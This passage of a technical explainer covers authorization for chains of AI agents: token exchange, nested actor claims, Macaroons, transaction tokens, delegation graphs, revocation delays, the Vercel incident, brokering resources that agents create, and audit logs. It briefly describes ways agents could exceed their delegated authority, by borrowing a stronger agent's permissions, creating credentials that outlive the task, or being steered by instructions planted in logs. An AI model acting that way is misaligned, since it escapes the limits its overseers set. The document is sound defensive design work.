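The simplest way to bring in `log-agent` is for `ops-agent` to forward its token, which allows reading checkout's logs and restarting checkout until 15:00. If it is a bearer token, `log-agent` can then restart checkout, although its job is only to read, and the server will record any restart under `ops-agent`. If `log-agent` forwards the token to the fault service, the service should reject it because the audience is wrong. But the service will then have a copy, which somebody there could use at the staging server until 15:00.

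Binding the token to a key with DPoP would prevent this, because `log-agent` doesn't have the private key. A developer who wants the call to work might then share the key between the agents, which would undo the protection.

With token exchange, each agent trades the token it has for one that suits its next call. Dana is the subject of all four tokens:

| Call | Audience | Current actor | Earlier actor | Scope |
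|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ops-agent` to the MCP server | MCP server | `ops-agent` | None | `checkout.logs.read checkout.restart` |
| `ops-agent` to `log-agent` | `log-agent` | `ops-agent` | None | `checkout.logs.read` |
| `log-agent` to the MCP server | MCP server | `log-agent` | `ops-agent` | `checkout.logs.read` |
| `log-agent` to the fault service | Fault service | `log-agent` | `ops-agent` | `faults.search` |

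The last row assumes that the fault service accepts tokens from the company's authorization server. The token in that row also discloses Dana's address and the names of internal agents to another company. Jones and colleagues want tokens to contain only the necessary data, which may mean replacing the user's name with a pseudonym.

### What nested actors can and cannot do

The third token in the table would contain these fields, among others:

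```json
{
  "aud": "https://ops-mcp.staging.example.com",
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.com/log-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/ops-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "checkout.logs.read",
  "exp": 1796136900
}
```

The outer `act` claim names the current actor, and the inner one names the agent that passed on the work. A longer chain would have more levels, and the innermost would name the first agent.

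A service that receives this token must not use the inner claim to decide whether to allow the request. Under the specification, earlier actors are "informational only", and the service may consider only the current actor and the token's top-level claims.

This rule can let a weak agent borrow a stronger one's permissions. Suppose `ticket-agent`, which may only read support tickets, asks `ops-agent` to restart checkout for Dana. The resulting token names `ops-agent` as the current actor, and `ops-agent` may restart services. The MCP server can't refuse on the ground that `ticket-agent` may not. The authorization server therefore has to apply the earlier agents' limits when it issues the token, by extending the intersection rule to every agent in the chain:

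allowed = U ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ ∩ T

*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) adopts this principle for systems with many agents. The principle's drawback is that an agent that only coordinates others must itself hold every permission its helpers will use. A company could avoid this by recording separately what an agent may do and what it may delegate.

The chain is also only as reliable as the server that wrote it. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that token exchange permits nested claims but doesn't define how to preserve or validate the delegation path. McGuinness, in *OAuth Actor Receipts*, adds that a service has to trust the latest issuer to have copied the earlier actors faithfully, and proposes separately signed evidence for each step. That trust is reasonable inside Dana's company,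 where one authorization server issues every token, but less so when the chain crosses into another organization with its own issuer.

### Tokens that can only shrink

In OAuth, only the authorization server can narrow a token, as *AIP* (2026) notes, so `ops-agent` has to contact it before each handover. Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, introduced for cloud services, let the holder narrow a token without contacting anyone. A Macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats and a signature. The service that issues it computes the first signature from a secret root key K:

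sig₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

HMAC is a function that combines a key and a message into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. To add a caveat, the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

sigᵢ = HMAC(sigᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

The token carries only the latest signature. For Dana's job, the caveats might accumulate like this:

| Who adds the caveat | Caveat |
|---|---|
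| The issuer | environment = staging |
| The issuer | service = checkout |
| The issuer | operation is "read logs" or "restart" |
| The issuer | time before 15:00 |
| `ops-agent`, before handing over | operation = "read logs" |
| `ops-agent`, before handing over | time before 14:55 |

If `log-agent` deleted the fifth caveat, it would need the signature from before `ops-agent` added it, and it never received that. The target service recomputes the whole chain from K and requires every caveat to hold for the request. If P is the set of operations the original token allowed and Cᵢ the set that satisfies caveat i, the token now allows

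P ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Adding caveats to a Macaroon can reduce its permissions or leave them unchanged, but can't expand them. This guarantee holds only if the root key stays secret and the service understands and enforces every caveat. `ops-agent` doesn't have to add any caveats, and if it forwards its Macaroon unchanged, it passes on all of the Macaroon's permissions.

Macaroons are also bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it within the limits of its caveats. Madden (2024) describes a design in which ordinary OAuth fields can serve as caveats, including the field that binds a token to a key. Madden also lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use Macaroons. Only a party with the root key can verify a Macaroon, which makes Macaroons awkward to use between companies.

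A token's final list of caveats shows what the holder may do but not who added each one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore keeps an explicit record of who delegated to whom, so that policies can depend on the delegation path.

CAPMAS passes permissions between agents using tokens called Macaroons. Before any agent starts, the company's identity system compares the user's request with descriptions of all available permissions and puts the closest matches into the first token. Veski and colleagues report that this step captured every permission a task needed about 90% of the time and took under 20 milliseconds, with more than 3,100 API endpoints to choose from. In the remaining cases, an agent would have to go back for a new token, because permissions can't be added to an existing Macaroon.

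CAPMAS narrowed tokens 30 times faster than token exchange and made about half as many network calls. With two agents, the difference is probably too small to notice next to the time a model takes to answer, but it could matter when hundreds of agents share a task. Services still need the central system to validate each token. Veski and colleagues assume that the agents' code can be trusted and that only the models' reasoning can go wrong.

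### Transaction tokens

The staging MCP server may need several internal services to carry out one restart. It could call a deployment service, which then calls a notification service. *Transaction tokens*, an unfinished IETF standard, protect the details of the request along such a path. In the version of July 2026, Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, describe roughly this sequence:

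1. The MCP server receives the restart call with Dana's access token.
2. It sends that token and the details of the call to a transaction token service, which the company runs.
3. The service returns a signed token that lasts minutes or less. The token contains Dana's identity, a transaction identifier, a narrow scope and the details: restart, checkout, staging.
4. The MCP server sends the new token to the deployment service, which checks the signature, the expiry time and the company's identifier.
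5. The deployment service passes the token on unmodified with its own calls.

If an attacker controls the deployment service and changes "checkout" to "payments" in a later call, the next service can compare the call with the token and find the difference. The attacker also can't take Dana's access token from the transaction token, because the specification forbids including it.

These tokens work only inside one trust domain, a group of systems under common security policies, and a single logical service issues them in each domain. Every internal service has to make the comparison itself, since the specification doesn't define how to do it. A stolen token can be reused until it expires. A service can store transaction identifiers and reject repeats, but this is difficult when several copies of the service share no memory. It would also block a legitimate agent that reads the logs twice in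 one transaction.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) extends the design to chains of agents. Each agent exchanges the token for a replacement before calling the next service. The replacement can only narrow the scope, and it records the first agent, the latest agent and the number of steps between them. The draft's `act` claim never changes, so it still names `ops-agent` when `log-agent` is calling. A service that reads `act` as the current actor, its meaning in token exchange, would identify the wrong agent.

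The fault service is outside the company and must not accept the company's transaction tokens. The IETF's *Txn-Token Chaining Profile* (2026) covers carrying a transaction's context across that boundary.

### Checking the chain in a graph

A company can store the delegation chain centrally and check it at each request, instead of putting it in a token. Ibrahim and Li's relationship-based system does this by recording one link when Dana delegates to `ops-agent` and another when `ops-agent` delegates to `log-agent`. A company can also limit the number of steps in a chain.

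Ibrahim and Li prove that if their system allows agent a to use object o, then some person u exists such that:

- u has the same permission for o under the company's existing rules;
- an unbroken path of valid delegations leads from u to a;
- a has an active session in a part of the organization that covers o.

An agent therefore fails its next check once no such person remains, and nobody has to cancel its tokens.

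The proof guarantees that some authorized person delegated to the agent, but not that this person made the request. Suppose Dana delegates to `ops-agent`, and so does Sam, the contractor who may read only logs. The published schema links each session to an agent but not to a particular user, so while `ops-agent` works for Sam, the system could find Dana's delegation and allow a restart that Sam isn't allowed to perform. The company could prevent this by giving the agent a separate identity for each user or task.

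Ibrahim and Li also leave a formal treatment of narrowing to future work. Their proof covers the path of delegations, but whether each step passes on fewer permissions than the one before depends on how the company writes its rules.

In tests with up to about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. Some checks were much slower, which made the average check time in the larger tests roughly double that of the same system without agents. Recording a new delegation took 4 to 10 milliseconds.

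The approaches differ in what they guarantee and in what has to work:

| Approach | Guarantee | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nested `act` claims | A readable history of the agents involved | Issuers that copy the history and apply earlier agents' limits |
| Macaroons | A holder can't widen the token | A secret root key, and agents that narrow before handing over |
| Transaction tokens | Services can detect changes to the request | One trust domain, and services that compare each call with the token |
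| Delegation graph | An authorized person and a valid path exist at each check | Accurate links, and a check on every request |

For Dana's job, token exchange with a narrow scope at each step is enough, because the chain is short and the company controls both agents. The graph is worth considering when delegations change during a task or the company needs to withdraw them quickly.

### When Dana loses her access

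Suppose Dana changes teams at 14:50, while the agents are still working. What happens next depends on which credential or record the company changes and on what each service checks:

| What the company does | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Removes Dana's access to staging | The next call to any service that looks up her permissions | Calls to services that rely on the token alone, until it expires |
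| Withdraws her OAuth grant | New tokens under that grant | Tokens already issued, including exchanged ones |
| Disables `ops-agent` | New tokens for `ops-agent` | `log-agent`'s token, in which `ops-agent` is only an earlier actor |
| Removes the link from Dana to `ops-agent` in a graph | Both agents, at the next check, if no other path reaches them | Calls to services that don't consult the graph |
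| Discards a Macaroon's root key | Every Macaroon made from that key | Nothing, but other users' Macaroons stop too if they share the key |

The third row follows from the rule that earlier actors are listed only for information. An administrator who disables a misbehaving agent also has to find the agents it delegated to.

Short lifetimes don't limit the delay as much as they seem to, because an agent may be able to exchange one credential for another just before it expires. If nobody checks Dana's status during the exchanges, access can continue for up to

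L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ

where Lᵢ is the lifetime of the i-th credential. With a 15-minute access token, a 5-minute transaction token and a 15-minute AWS credential, that is 35 minutes. Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow a transaction token to outlast the token it came from, and a replacement to outlast the one before. They recommend limiting the number of replacements where this happens. They also let the transaction token service ask the authorization server whether an access token is still valid, which would catch Dana's change of team if the company had cancelled her token.

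With Macaroons, delays don't add up in this way, because every time limit in the chain still applies and access ends at the earliest one. Birgisson and colleagues also describe caveats that require fresh proof from another service. The issuer could require proof, no more than a minute old, that Dana still administers staging. `log-agent` would have to fetch that proof repeatedly, and access would end within a minute of her leaving. But the agents would stop working whenever the proof service was unavailable.

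### Actions that wait in a queue

Dana might approve a restart at 14:40 but ask the agent to wait until 02:00, when nobody is testing. Her token expires at 15:00. The queue can store her approval, and the scheduler can request a new token at 02:00. This is safer than storing a credential that lasts all night, which anyone who can read the queue could use.

That request needs its own check. Under the transaction token draft, an internal program without an incoming token can start a transaction for a user by signing a statement that names them. The token service has to decide which programs may do this. If it accepts the scheduler's statement without checking that Dana still works at the company, the restart goes ahead even if she left at 17:00.

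At 02:00, the scheduler should confirm that:

- Dana still has permission to restart checkout;
- the approval covers this time and nobody has cancelled it;
- checkout is still failing, since somebody may have repaired it at 18:00.

The facts behind the approval can stop being true before the approval expires. If any check fails, the scheduler should leave checkout alone and notify whoever now administers staging.

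### The Vercel incident

An OAuth grant may last for months, far longer than the hours a queued restart waits, because applications can often renew their access without asking the user again. According to SecurityBrief UK, connections between company accounts and AI tools often persist long after setup, largely unseen by the security team. One such connection led to an incident in April 2026 at Vercel, a company that hosts web applications.

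Vercel (2026) reports that the incident began at Context.ai, the maker of an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. An attacker compromised Context.ai, took over the employee's Google Workspace account, and used it to take over the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems and decrypted customers' environment variables (settings that an application reads when it runs). The attacker obtained only variables that customers hadn't marked as sensitive, but these could include API keys and database passwords.

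Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) describes the first step. The company released a product in June 2025 that let AI agents act in users' other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings appear to have permitted. Context.ai detected an intrusion in March, informed one customer and shut down the product's servers. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the attacker had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. The security company Trend Micro dates the original malware infection to about February.

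Neither company explains how the attacker went from a token to control of the whole Google account. They don't say whether the employee was still using the tool either, so it isn't clear that this was a forgotten grant. But the case does show that shutting down a service doesn't cancel the access users have given it. Somebody still had to revoke each grant, and Context.ai didn't know until April that it needed to.

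The access also spread so that no single revocation could end it. Withdrawing the Google grant wouldn't necessarily end a session at Vercel, and ending that session wouldn't change a database password the attacker had already read. Vercel therefore warned customers that deleting their projects or accounts wasn't enough, and told them to replace the exposed secrets first. It closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after disclosing it.

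Dana's company could reduce this risk by letting employees connect only applications that an administrator has approved, and by withdrawing grants that nobody has used for a month. It should also keep a list of the secrets that each account can read, so that it knows which ones to replace if an attacker takes over the account.

### Credentials and resources that an agent creates

Revoking Dana's grant also leaves in place the credentials and servers that the agents have created. Suppose `log-agent` creates an API key at the fault service so that it can submit more errors. The key isn't derived from Dana's token, and it may keep working for years. If an agent starts a temporary server to reproduce the fault, that server may have its own identity and permissions.

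Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that permission to create a resource shouldn't include permission to use whatever is delivered. In their example, a task allows an agent to spend $20 on one isolated server with read-only access. The price and the order are correct, but the server comes with an administrator's credential. Checks on the purchase can't detect this because they don't examine the server's permissions. A spending limit also doesn't stop an agent from enrolling four free workers when the task allows only one. The credential may still work after the purchase is refunded.

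Their design puts a broker between the agent and the provider:

1. The agent proposes the resource, and the broker checks that the task allows it.
2. The broker reserves any money or quota and sends the request to the provider.
3. It puts the result in quarantine, so the agent can't use it yet.
4. It determines from the provider's records what the resource can actually do.
5. It activates the resource only if those abilities, together with everything else the task has acquired, stay within the original limits.
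6. The agent gets a reference to the resource but never the underlying credential. The broker checks each later use.

For a single resource, the main condition in step 5 is

Authority(new resource) ⊆ Authority(task)

The check on the combination catches prohibited pairs, such as one resource that reads customer data and another that publishes.

In a test, a reference version of the design accepted all 20 legitimate sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a test with Docker, which runs programs in containers, none of 16 unsafe requests led to an unauthorized start. Zhu and Wang chose the cases themselves, so the results show that the rules work as written but don't measure how often real agents would get around them. The design also requires every request to go through the broker, and the provider to report the new resource's permissions accurately. If a report is incomplete, the broker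 has to refuse the request.

A company without such a broker can still do part of this. It can stop agents from creating credentials, or attach a task identifier and an expiry time to everything they create. At the end of Dana's task, a cleanup program that the agent doesn't control could delete the API key and the test server.

### The log entry

After an incident, investigators need to establish who asked for an action, which agent carried it out, under what grant and with whose approval. The answers may name different people. Suppose company policy requires Lee, who is responsible for checkout's data, to approve sending any of it outside. The entry for `log-agent`'s call to the fault service could contain:

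| Question | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | `dana@example.com` | `sub` in the verified token |
| Which agent acted? | `log-agent` | The outer `act` claim |
| Which agent passed on the work? | `ops-agent` | The inner `act` claim |
| What did it do? | Sent 12 lines of checkout's logs to the fault service at 14:52 | The call itself |
| Under what grant? | Grant 118, through token `9b20e4`, with scope `faults.search` | The token and the authorization server's records |
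| Who approved? | `lee@example.com`, at 14:51, for these 12 lines | The approval record |
| Which rule allowed it? | Version 42 of the outbound data policy | The policy engine |
| What did it create? | Nothing | The fault service's response |
| Which task was it part of? | Transaction `c41f` | The transaction token service |

Nested `act` claims are useful here because they record the history of delegation, which the log should include. The gateway, not the agent, should write the entry. It should also record refused calls, which may be the first sign that somebody has planted instructions in a log the agent reads.

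Each log entry covers one call, so investigators have to join entries from several systems. Because token exchange doesn't link the old token to the new one, the authorization server has to log both identifiers at each exchange, or nobody can trace token `9b20e4` back to Dana's grant. Raut's draft makes tracing easier by keeping the same transaction identifier whenever a token is replaced, so a search for `c41f` finds each service the task reached. Investigators can trace the task only as far as the fault service unless its operator agrees to record the identifier too.

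The log must not contain complete tokens, because anyone who can read the log might use them. Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow it to include a hash of the token, or the token's contents without the signature, as long as personal data is left out. This is a particular concern for Dana's company, because `log-agent` routinely reads logs and might find a token that still works.
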